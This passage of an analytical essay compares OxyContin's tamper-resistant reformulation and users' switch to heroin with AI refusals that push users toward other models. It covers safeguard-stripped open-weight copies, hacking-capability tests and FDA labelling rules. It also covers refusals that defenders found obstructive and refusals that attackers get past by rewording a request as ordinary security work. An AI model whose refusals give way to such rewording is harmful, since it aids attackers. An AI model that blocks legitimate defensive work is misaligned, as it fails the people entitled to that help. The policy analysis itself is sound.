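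By 2012, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse came with about 51 more heroin treatment admissions per 100,000 people, or roughly 30 for every extra heroin death. So the extra deaths also don't seem to come from just a handful of people who switched and quickly died.

Deaths from prescription opioids such as oxycodone, however, appear to have fallen. Alpert and colleagues found no net change in overdose deaths from all drugs combined, which puts *s* × *h* in the break-even rule somewhere around 1. Their estimates of the total were imprecise, so the tablet could still have prevented or caused a moderate number of deaths by 2013.

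### One heroin death for each death prevented

Evans and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They looked for the month when the trend in monthly heroin deaths changed most sharply, testing each month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 by fitting one curve to the deaths before it and another to the deaths after it. The sharpest change came in September 2010, the month after Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet.

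Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010. The researchers ran the same test on seven other opioids and found no significant downturn in any of them that quarter, so the cause seems to have been specific to oxycodone.

They also sorted states into four groups, by whether each state was high or low in oxycodone received per person and in heroin death rate in 2008 and 2009. They used the heroin death rate as a rough guide to how easily people could buy heroin. After August 2010, heroin deaths rose most in states that were high on both measures.

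The combined death rate from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change in three of the four groups of states, but not in the group with both a lot of oxycodone and a lot of heroin. Among the high-oxycodone states, the difference between those with a lot of heroin and those with less was unlikely to be due to chance. The new tablet may therefore have saved lives where heroin was hard to find.

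Evans and colleagues found no statistically significant break in combined deaths nationally, and from this they state that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. The test doesn't support a claim that strong, because failing to detect a change doesn't show that the two numbers matched. A national average change near zero could also result from fewer deaths in some states and more in others.

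### Deaths after 2013

Both teams acknowledged that three or four years might be too short to see the main benefit. People already dependent on OxyContin might turn to heroin, but a tablet that is harder to abuse might stop others from becoming dependent. Evans and colleagues roughly estimated the long-run benefit at only about 120 fewer deaths a year.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017 to see whether fewer people were becoming dependent. If so, the link between earlier OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths should have weakened over time. It grew stronger until 2016 and weakened only in 2017.

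From 2013, deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, also began to climb faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. By 2017, a typical difference in earlier misuse between states (one standard deviation, or 0.23 percentage points) meant 4.5 more of these deaths per 100,000 people. For overdose deaths of all kinds, the figure was 4.7.

Powell and Pacula's explanation is that the new tablet sent many customers to illegal dealers, who met the demand by adding fentanyl to heroin because it was cheap and extremely strong. Cocaine deaths rose in the same states, but the pattern nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded deaths that also involved synthetic opioids. Fentanyl had probably got into the cocaine supply, or people were taking the two together. Some of the people who died may never have used OxyContin.

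According to this study, the new tablet raised the national overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017, to more than twice what it would otherwise have been. In a country of about 325 million people, the 2017 increase amounts to nearly 38,000 deaths.

That number needs more caution than the earlier results. It again depends on a hypothetical state without OxyContin misuse, and it implies that overdose deaths would have gradually declined after 2010 if Purdue had kept the old tablet. Powell and Pacula suggest that better policies could have caused such a decline, but concede that they may have extrapolated too far.

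Over seven years, other differences between states could also have affected deaths. Evans and colleagues describe how heroin users east of the Mississippi traditionally bought white powder, while those to the west bought a dark, sticky form called black tar. Fentanyl may have spread faster in the east because it mixes more easily into powder. Powell and Pacula found that neighbouring states often had very different rates of OxyContin misuse, which makes a purely regional explanation less likely. The evidence that the tablet contributed to later deaths is fairly good, but the number of deaths it contributed to is uncertain.

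They also looked for a fall in new cases of dependence, using admissions of people who had never been in treatment before. These admissions rose faster in the states most exposed to the change. People can be dependent for years before they seek treatment, so the tablet may have protected some people, but any such effect was too small to show up in admissions by 2017.

### Whether heroin use was rising anyway

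In a 2016 review, Wilson Compton, Christopher Jones and Grant Baldwin objected that the new tablet and other limits on prescription opioids could not be the main cause of the heroin epidemic, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. *Vital Signs*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, supports their point about timing. It estimated that 517,000 people were abusing or dependent on heroin in 2013, nearly 150% more than in 2007.

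Another CDC report, *Increases in Heroin Overdose Deaths*, covered 28 states from 2010 to 2012. Deaths from heroin and deaths from prescription opioids tended to rise or fall together. If people were simply swapping pills for heroin, heroin deaths should instead have risen most where prescription opioid deaths fell most.

Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but reply that this doesn't explain why the trend changed so abruptly in 2010. The earlier rise was also about the same in states with high and low OxyContin misuse, so it can't explain the gap that opened between them after 2010.

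The 28-state result is less of a problem than it seems, because a state where dependence is spreading will tend to have more deaths from both pills and heroin, whatever happens to one brand of tablet. The CDC compared heroin deaths with deaths from all prescription opioids, while the economists compared heroin deaths with earlier misuse of the product that had changed.

The crackdown on Florida's pain clinics is a more serious rival explanation. By 2010 the state had more than 900 of them, many of which sold opioids on the spot to anyone who asked, and customers drove in from as far as Ohio. A quarter of all US oxycodone shipments went to Florida in 2009. Closing the clinics would have cut off many of the same people as the new OxyContin did, at almost the same time.

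Evans and colleagues separated the two by comparing states where many of the clinics' customers lived with states where few did. In the states with few customers, heroin deaths began rising faster in August 2010. In the states with many, heroin deaths also accelerated around then, but the sharpest change in trend came in October 2011, when the last parts of Florida's new law took effect. By the end of 2014, heroin deaths had risen 3.5-fold in the states with few customers and 4.5-fold in the states with many. The researchers conclude that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the rise in the states with many customers.

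Something similar may explain a result from West Virginia. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) analysed 9,419 opioid deaths there between 2005 and 2020 in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*. They found that a turning point in the third quarter of 2011, when shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets peaked, fitted the shift toward heroin and fentanyl deaths better than one a year earlier, when the new OxyContin arrived. OxyContin had never made up most of the opioid tablets shipped to the state.

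Evans and colleagues classed West Virginia among the states that depended on Florida's clinics, so their account would predict a turning point there in late 2011. That timing need not apply to the rest of the country, and Alpert and colleagues still found a link between OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths when they left West Virginia out.

Lundstrom and colleagues also cite an analysis in which most people who had misused OxyContin moved first to generic long-acting oxycodone. If so, many people may have turned to heroin only after the generic pills became scarce too. The new tablet would then be one of several causes, and the 80% figure would be too high. Displacement would still be part of the explanation, since a shortage of pills blocks users just as a hard tablet does. The new OxyContin very probably caused a substantial part of the early rise in heroin deaths, but nobody has established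 how much.

### How Opana ER users moved from snorting to injecting

People can also keep using the same pill but take it in a more dangerous way. Opana ER, made by Endo, contains the strong opioid oxymorphone. Endo told the FDA in 2012 that its new crush-resistant version would discourage abuse, according to GBH's *How a Painkiller Designed to Deter Abuse Helped Spark an HIV Outbreak* (2016). The new pill deterred many people from snorting it, but a significant number began injecting it instead.

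*Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) describes a later outbreak in a rural county in southeastern Indiana that normally had fewer than five new HIV cases a year. State officials began investigating 11 cases on January 23, 2015, and had diagnosed 135 people by April 21. Most were from one community and were connected through partners who injected oxymorphone with shared syringes.

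A later study covered 181 of the infected people. The Hospitalist's *Indiana HIV outbreak linked to injection use of oxymorphone* reports that 159 of them, or 88%, had injected extended-release oxymorphone in the past year, while only 47 said they occasionally injected heroin. Most had therefore not switched from the reformulated pill to an illegal drug. By March 2017 the outbreak had reached 215 cases, according to Connecticut Public (2017).

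FDA researchers concluded that the new version had caused "a marked shift in the route by which the drug is abused", and their data suggested that this had happened beyond Indiana too. By moving people from snorting to injecting, the new pill made an HIV outbreak far more likely, though an outbreak still required shared needles and someone who already carried the virus.

Indiana's health commissioner, Jerome Adams, told the FDA's advisers to ask, "Are you helping more people than you're hurting?" The break-even rule is a numerical version of that question, but Opana ER shows how easily a narrow measure can give the wrong answer. Anyone who counted only snorting would have judged the new pill a success. Counting the people who misused Opana ER could also have missed the problem, because many of them had misused the old pill too. Since HIV spreads, the harm from switching to injection extended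 beyond the people who switched. Endo withdrew the pill in 2017 at the FDA's request.

### Pentazocine, Australia and Canada

The first abuse-deterrent opioid in the United States, a version of the painkiller Talwin (pentazocine), looked like a clear success. *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes how, by the mid-1970s, people were injecting Talwin with another medicine for a high similar to heroin's. In 1982 its maker added the antagonist naloxone, which can cause withdrawal in dependent people who inject the pill.

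Misuse of Talwin then fell steeply, along with arrests and emergency visits. Officials credited the new formula, but heroin also became cheaper and easier to get in the same decade. DiMario and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the naloxone, the cheaper heroin or both could have caused the decline.

If cheap heroin drew people away from Talwin, many of them were no safer, but the figures for Talwin would have looked just as good. Nobody estimated how the change to Talwin affected heroin deaths, as Alpert and colleagues did for OxyContin, so the case is weaker evidence for antagonists than it first seems. The threat of withdrawal probably stopped some people from injecting the pill, but it gave dependent users no reason to stop using opioids.

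Australia replaced its OxyContin tablets with a tamper-resistant version in 2014. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review cites a 57% fall in abuse, but that figure covers only OxyContin and only the first six months. We can't tell from it whether people gave up opioids, took other pills or turned to heroin, so Australia can't yet be used as an example of a tamper-resistant pill that didn't push users to other drugs.

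An unprotected version of the drug came back in Canada but not in the United States. Purdue was the only legal maker of OxyContin in America, so no other company could supply the old tablet once Purdue stopped shipping it. In Canada, generic long-acting oxycodone without tamper resistance appeared within a year of the new tablet. *Trends and uptake of new formulations of controlled‐release oxycodone in Canada* tracked pharmacy sales until April 2016, when the generics made up 55% of long-acting oxycodone tablets in Quebec but less than 30% in every other province.

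Total pharmacy sales of long-acting oxycodone still fell by 45% between February 2012 and April 2016, from 26.4 to 14.6 tablets per 100 people. The easier-to-crush pill was evidently not enough to restore the old level. But these sales were prescriptions, most of them presumably for patients who never crushed their tablets, so they don't show what people who misused the drug did. Doctors were also becoming more careful with opioids for other reasons.

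### Supply and dependence

Much of the difference between these cases depends on what other drugs people could get. Evans and colleagues' four groups of states are the best evidence, because the tablet was the same everywhere and only local conditions varied. Far more people could get heroin by 2010 than a generation earlier. By Evans and colleagues' figures, a pure gram cost over $3,000 in 1981 but under $500 by 2012, after adjusting for inflation. Mexican suppliers had expanded from the big cities into suburbs and small towns, where drivers delivered heroin to customers. Heroin had also become pure enough to smoke or snort, so new users no longer had to start by injecting it.

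With Opana ER, the substitute was even easier to reach, because users already had the pill and only had to change how they took it. When a barrier blocks one route better than another, users can switch to the less protected route, which may be more dangerous. OxyContin's barrier was similar, but it reduced injecting as well as snorting, so the people it blocked had to look for another drug.

The other main factor is dependence. An occasional user can go without a pill that becomes a nuisance to use, but someone who will be in withdrawal by evening has to find a replacement that day. In surveys from late 2010 to 2014, Evans and colleagues found that less than 1% of people who had used painkillers recreationally in the past year had ever tried heroin, but 79% of current heroin users had started with painkillers. Household surveys miss many of the heaviest users, but the contrast suggests that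 a small minority of painkiller users did most of the switching.

The same tablet can therefore help one group and hurt another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of dependent users and 2% of everyone else switch to heroin when a pill becomes hard to abuse. With heroin 3.3 times as deadly, the safeguard reduces deaths if dependent users make up less than about 36% of the people it blocks, and increases deaths if their share is higher. The real share of dependent users may well have been high, because a hard tablet mostly obstructs people who snort or inject, and they are more likely to be dependent than people who occasionally swallow a pill.

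Alpert and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistant pills might do more good in countries where opioid misuse is only beginning, because fewer people there already depend on the drug. Where dependence is already common, they expect better results from treating it, or from measures that also limit heroin and other substitutes. Purdue sold the original OxyContin for 14 years before it changed the tablet, long enough for many people to become dependent on it.

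## Where blocked AI users can go

People who couldn't crush the new OxyContin tablet often switched to a deadlier drug. Users can likewise switch models when an AI model refuses their requests, and most of the alternatives are legal and some are cheaper. Nobody has counted how many users switch, but government institutes and companies have tested how good the alternatives are.

### The routes open to a refused user

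| Route | What it takes | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Another closed model | An account | Little if the model answers, though its provider can still notice and ban the user |
| An open-weight model that seldom refuses | A hosting service or rented hardware | Some ability, compared with the best closed models |
| A stripped copy | Finding a copy worth trusting, and running it or paying someone who does | Usually little, compared with the original open-weight model |
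| No AI | Time and skill | The model's help |

A user whom GLM-5.3 refuses can switch to a copy with the refusals removed, which is an almost perfect substitute because it has the same abilities. A closed model has no such copy unless someone steals its weights, so a user it refuses has to settle for a different and usually weaker model.

Blocked users can also continue without AI. The news site Axios noted in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that researchers can already find many of the same software flaws without the most advanced models. A hacker refused by every model could still attack, so a refusal prevents at most the harm that the model's help would have added.

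### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. It depends on the best substitute each person can get, so the same model can add a lot of risk from one user and none from another.

One of CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, illustrates the subtraction. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro about 32% and OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 about 70%. For someone who could use only open-weight models, the release of GLM-5.2 added about seven percentage points rather than 39. Someone with unrestricted access to GPT-5.5 gained nothing. Puzzle scores don't measure harm, but an estimate of the harm a release adds also needs to subtract what people could already do with other models.

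Blocked users can also fall back on their own skill. The newsletter mtslive argues in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that Anthropic's Mythos is much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in an amateur's hands, but that the difference matters less to a state with hundreds of expert hackers. That seems right for tasks the experts can already do, though a stronger model would still let them attack more targets at once.

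For the same reason, refusals in an open-weight model can achieve only so much, even if nobody can remove them. If GLM-5.3's refusals had been permanent, an attacker could still have used GLM-5.2, so the refusals would have withheld only the capabilities that GLM-5.3 added. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The refusals were therefore worth having, but copies without them appeared within days.

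Marginal risk can also be misleading when releases come quickly. Suppose each of six models adds seven points over the one before. An assessor who compares each model only with its predecessor could consider every increase minor and approve all six, although together they add 42 points. Comparing every model with those available on a fixed date would avoid this, but the latest developer would then get the blame for what earlier ones had already released.

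### How far open models trail closed ones

The four-to-seven-month gap that AISI reported in July 2026 comes from two kinds of hacking test. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security training and others for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

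AISI also ran the models ten times each on a simulated attack against a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also have no defenders.

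The open-weight models were also cheaper, at their developers' advertised prices:

| Models compared | Cost of a long attack run (100 million tokens) | Average cost of tasks both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

A low price helped draw OxyContin users to heroin, and it could draw people to open-weight models even when no closed model has refused them. But the cheapest model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was better at some tasks than others. On the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that was not among the best even then.

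DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly when it had to work out how a finished program functions. The testers got past these refusals easily and didn't need to remove either model's safeguards.

CAISI also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, though some early reports rated it higher. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put its general ability to work as an agent close to that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and cited two security companies that found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. On the harder task of turning a known flaw into a working attack, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. Evidently, a model can be a good substitute for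 defensive work such as reading logs but a poor one for building a working attack.

GLM-5.3 narrowed that difference two months later. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI assessed it on September 17 and ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They also compare its ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading closed models still did better.

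The size of the remaining gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the measure. Using an Epoch AI index that combines several hacking tests, Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Since GLM-5.3 launched in August, those models date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's comparison implies a gap of only four or five months. The estimates probably differ partly because the index averages over many skills, and a model can catch up at one skill while lagging at others.

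Either figure understates how much changed for would-be attackers. Most never had access to Mythos Preview, and the closed models they could use had safeguards. Their best substitute before August was another open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

### A model that seldom refuses

Users often don't need a copy with the safeguards removed, because some open-weight models comply with dangerous requests as they are. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The design company ZURB, in its own account of the test, adds that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

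How often GLM-5.2 refused CAISI's requests depended on the task. It refused most of the 30 hacking requests that CAISI wrote with a plainly malicious purpose, but none of the ten exploit-development tasks, which asked it to build an attack on a known flaw without stating any bad intent. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

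The model's refusals thus seem to depend mainly on how a request is worded. They will stop someone who announces a crime, which protects impulsive and careless people. But an attacker can easily get past them by describing the job as ordinary security work, the same description most defenders would truthfully give.

SaferAI used the model through a hosted service, while CAISI ran the weights on its own servers. The model did not refuse exploit work in either case, so the host's controls apparently added little protection against it. A user whom Claude had refused could have used such a service without downloading anything.

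### What happened in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It used the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5 but sent high-risk security questions to a safer model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to disable both models for all users. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the department cited a reported way around the safeguards and worries about foreign access, and Anthropic complied within hours.

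The next day, Saturday, June 13, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, calls a weekend release unusual and suspects that Z.ai wanted to take advantage of the anger at Anthropic over hidden safeguards in Fable 5. CAISI dates the release of the weights to June 16.

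So a substitute was available almost at once, and no American order could withdraw it. Its availability doesn't show how many people switched.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available and did better than GLM-5.2 on most of CAISI's tests, so many customers probably moved to one of those or returned to the model they had used the week before. Some of GLM-5.2's first users had never tried Fable 5 and would have wanted a cheap new model whatever the government did. The order also took less away from people who wanted help with attacks than it appears to, because Fable 5 already diverted their questions.

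The economists who studied OxyContin could compare more and less exposed states, but nobody has published a similar breakdown for June 2026.

### Defenders who had to switch

The clearest known case of switching is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face first tried the closed models Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It had to submit many real attack commands, which set off the providers' safeguards. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face complains that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

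Hugging Face's security team used GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines, to reconstruct the order of events, identify which passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours, whereas such work usually takes days. CAISI's tests suggest that the ordinary version of the model was enough because it rarely refused security work that didn't sound malicious.

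Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it benefits from the story, but it has no obvious reason to invent the refusals. The case drew wide attention, and Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model got even more notice than the break-in.

Pain patients are only partly comparable to Hugging Face. A patient who cannot swallow a hard tablet may have a good reason to need another medicine, as Hugging Face had for needing another model. But the patient must go through a doctor and might get nothing suitable, whereas Hugging Face could download a good substitute immediately. The substitute also did Hugging Face no obvious harm, while a patient who turned to street opioids would run a serious risk of death.

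The timing was lucky, however, because GLM-5.2's weights had been public for only about a month. A year earlier, the best open-weight model might have been too weak for the job. A smaller company might also lack the hardware or staff to run such a model during an emergency.

Developers of closed models have tried to help defenders by verifying who they are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. Axios reported that OpenAI also made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June. Registration works well for a security firm that signs up in advance, but less well for a team that first realises it needs access during an attack. Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software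 should have advanced tools too.

Nobody knows how many defenders have switched models because of refusals. If many have, counting refusals as prevented misuse would overstate a safeguard's benefit, because some of the people it stopped were defenders.

### Warnings and attacks

Anthropic warned in April 2026 that when abilities like those of Mythos Preview spread, the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe". In September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but added that defenders could benefit too. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, had already warned that attackers could use open-weight models to search privately for unknown flaws and to run long scams with little supervision. Saxe concludes that public debate should stop focusing on denying attackers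 access.

Lambert disagreed in an early October post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that supposedly made Mythos dangerous, yet more than a month after its release there was "little public evidence that much has changed". If Mythos itself had leaked in April, Lambert wrote, security incidents would have become more frequent, but society would have been "more or less fine". Lambert described the alarm over open weights as a testable prediction that would probably be proved wrong.

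The argument is a fair reply to people who predicted immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about ordinary marginal risk, because an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with a provider, and the victim usually sees the damage but not the model that helped cause it. Suppose investigators publicly link an attack to the model behind it within the first few weeks only 5% of the time. If criminals had carried out ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3, there would still be a 60% chance that none had been publicly linked to it (0.95^10). If investigators made the link half the time, that chance would be only 0.1%, and the absence of public links would be good evidence against that many attacks. The true rate is unknown, but for open-weight models it is probably closer to 5%.

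Soon afterwards, many critical flaws in widely used software were disclosed in a rush that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (October 30, 2026), Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but wrote, "I'm nervous about it". Lambert also conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

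The best-known incidents of that period don't appear to have involved GLM-5.3. Security researchers found the PHP2Shell flaws in the PHP programming language during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the hackers hijacked Binance's own AI tool.

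*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists more than a dozen incidents from the weeks before November 30. It does not name an AI model behind any of them, and some were not attacks, such as a faulty router upgrade that grounded flights. Public evidence up to the end of November therefore still supports Lambert's narrow claim that nobody has tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

Experiments give more reason for concern. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing. Just visiting a malicious website could have let an attacker steal a user's files and saved passwords.

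Lambert correctly points out that an attacker would still have to set up such a website, and that finding a flaw is only one of several steps. But criminals have lured people to malicious websites for decades, and the step GLM-5.3 performed used to require rare skill. The experiment is good evidence that the model could add to harm, though it doesn't show that anyone has used it that way. Defenders can also deliver fixes faster, which would leave attackers less time to exploit flaws, whatever model they have.

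### The break-even rule for AI

The break-even rule multiplies *s*, the share of blocked users who switch, by *h*, the relative harm of what they switch to. Heroin's *h* was about 3.3, but a substitute AI model will often have an *h* of 1 or less. If *h* is at most 1, switching can cancel a refusal's benefit, but it can't make the refusal harmful on balance among the people it blocks.

With harm measured as what AI adds to a person's other means, some invented cases look like this:

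| Case | *s* | *h* | Change in harm from blocked users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model refuses, and some users move to a weaker open one | 60% | 0.7 | −58% |
| An open-weight model refuses, and some users find a stripped copy | 60% | 1 | −40% |
| The same, but nearly everyone finds a copy | 95% | 1 | −5% |
| A closed model refuses, and users move to an equally able model that nobody monitors | 90% | 1.2 | +8% |

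The last case matters because *h* includes more than ability. Someone who would soon have been banned from a closed model can use a slightly weaker one on a private machine for months, and so might do more damage. This risk applies mainly to safeguards on closed models, since people who run an open-weight model themselves were already unmonitored.

Removable safeguards usually fall in the middle rows. The substitute is as good as the original, so the benefit depends almost entirely on how many people don't look for it. Curious and impulsive users may well have a low *s*, while a determined attacker's is close to 100%. Those attackers probably account for most of the worst harm, so the average *s* across all refused users would overstate the safeguard's benefit unless it gave more weight to dangerous users.

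The rule also leaves out defenders. A refusal that delays an investigation by two days adds harm even if no attacker ever switches models.

### How to measure switching

An experiment could estimate *s* for ordinary users. Researchers would recruit volunteers who use AI for security work and agree to let software record which AI tools they use. The volunteers would bring harmless requests that models sometimes refuse, such as explaining a well-known piece of malicious code. The researchers would refuse half of these requests at random and answer the rest, then record for a week whether each volunteer tried another closed model, used an open-weight one, looked for a stripped copy or gave up.

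The group that got answers is essential because some people would use a second model even without being refused. If 30% of the refused group and 20% of the answered group turned to an open-weight model, the refusal caused only ten of those 30 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points. Experts could then grade the work people produced with the substitute to estimate roughly how well it replaced the original model.

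Researchers would learn little about criminals from volunteers with harmless requests, and they can't ethically give people real help with attacks to study the effects. They could study a wider population by using sudden changes in access, as the economists did with OxyContin. The June order is a good candidate because it also ended suddenly. The government let Anthropic restore its models on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

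A marketplace such as OpenRouter, which sells access to both closed and open-weight models, could compare customers who had relied heavily on Anthropic before June 12 with similar customers who had not. Excitement about the launch of GLM-5.2 should have raised its use in both groups, so a larger rise among the Anthropic customers would suggest switching. A fall in their use of it after July 1 would strengthen that evidence. The comparison would still miss people who downloaded the weights and ran them at home, as a careful attacker would.

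## How drug regulators credited tamper resistance

A pill can be harder to snort without preventing any overdoses, so a regulator has to decide which benefits its maker may claim. The FDA's 2015 guidance ties each label claim to the ways of taking the pill that the company has tested. Before the pill goes on sale, the label can say only that the pill's properties should deter abuse. The company needs evidence from real-world use to say that they have reduced it.

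The guidance doesn't require abuse deterrence for approval. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, noted that companies whose drugs deter abuse better might still gain a marketing advantage.

### From laboratory tests to real use

The FDA sorts evidence of tamper resistance into four categories. For the first, technicians try to defeat the pill's protections, starting with simple methods and moving to more sophisticated ones until something works. They record the effort required and compare the result with those for other products.

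In the second category of studies, researchers give volunteers the pill, both intact and after tampering, and measure how much opioid reaches the blood and how fast. Speed matters because people tend to find a drug more attractive when it acts quickly.

In the third category, experienced recreational users rate how much they like the drug on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Let *C* be the average peak score for an ordinary opioid and *T* the score for the new pill after tampering. The new pill passes if

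*C* − *T* > *d* × (*C* − 50)

by enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The company chooses *d*, a number between 0 and 1, before the trial. If *C* is 90 and *d* is 0.25, the new pill has to score below 80. If *d* is 0.5, it has to score below 70. The FDA sets no minimum for *d*, so a pass means little to anyone who doesn't know which value the company chose. A second analysis checks whether more than half of the volunteers individually liked the new pill less by at least that proportion, in case a few people pulled down the average.

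The fourth category covers studies done after the pill goes on sale. These studies have to measure abuse both overall and by each route, and compare the pill with other opioids so that a national decline in abuse isn't mistaken for a benefit of the new design. Street prices and online discussions can add context but can't replace these studies. The FDA doesn't specify how large a reduction must be, because a reduction that matters today may not matter once better pills are available.

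The guidance includes sample label texts:

| Evidence | What the label can say | What it has to admit |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests alone | Expected to deter injecting | People can still snort or swallow the drug |
| Laboratory tests and drug levels | Expected to deter injecting, snorting, and swallowing after tampering | People can still abuse the pill by swallowing it intact |
| Drug levels and liking scores, for a pill with an antagonist | Expected to deter the same three routes | Abuse by all three is still possible |
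| Studies after sale, combined with earlier tests | Has reduced abuse in the community | Some injecting and snorting is still possible, and the design doesn't deter swallowing intact pills |

The first three texts also need a warning that such tests may not fully predict what happens after release. The FDA can revise a label if later studies don't confirm the benefit, if users switch to a more dangerous way of taking the drug, or if they learn to defeat the design. A new pill that is easier to tamper with than an approved version of the same opioid may get no tamper-resistance claim.

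### How the FDA used its advisers

The FDA often asks committees of outside experts to vote on these claims. Miller, Dart and colleagues (2017), in *Insights and issues from FDA Advisory Committee meetings on abuse-deterrent opioids*, reviewed seven such decisions made between September 2015 and April 2017. The agency approved the five products whose approval and claims the committees had supported, and neither of the other two. For four of the five, they list votes on separate routes:

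| Product | Swallowing after tampering | Snorting | Injecting | Claims the FDA allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantrela ER | 14–3 for | 14–3 for | 16–1 for | All three |
| Troxyca ER | 9–6 against | 11–4 for | 9–6 for | All three |
| Arymo ER | 16–3 for | 18–1 for | 18–1 for | Injecting only |
| RoxyBond | No vote listed | 19–1 for | 16–4 for | Snorting and injecting |

The FDA gave Troxyca a label claim that most of its advisory committee opposed, and withheld two from Arymo that nearly all members supported. Miller and colleagues explain that the agency may interpret the data differently from the committee, or another company may hold the exclusive right to a claim. A missing claim therefore doesn't always mean that a pill failed the test. Doctors comparing two labels could think one product is weaker when a rival's exclusive right kept the claim off its label.

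Few committee members had tested abuse deterrence themselves. They relied on briefing papers, an hour-long company presentation and an hour or two of questions. Miller and colleagues had helped prepare for most of the meetings, and their article is partly advice to companies on how to succeed at them.

### OxyContin's label and the bar on generics

The main limit of the new OxyContin was clear before its approval in April 2010. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes a December 2009 FDA review as saying that the new tablets would not protect people from overdose if they took extra tablets intact. According to the review, the agency's advisers generally thought it was essential to study abuse of the drug after its release.

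Three years later, on April 16, 2013, the FDA allowed the claims about injecting and snorting. At the same time, it announced that Purdue had withdrawn the original tablet for safety reasons, and that the agency would no longer accept or approve generic versions relying on that tablet's approval.

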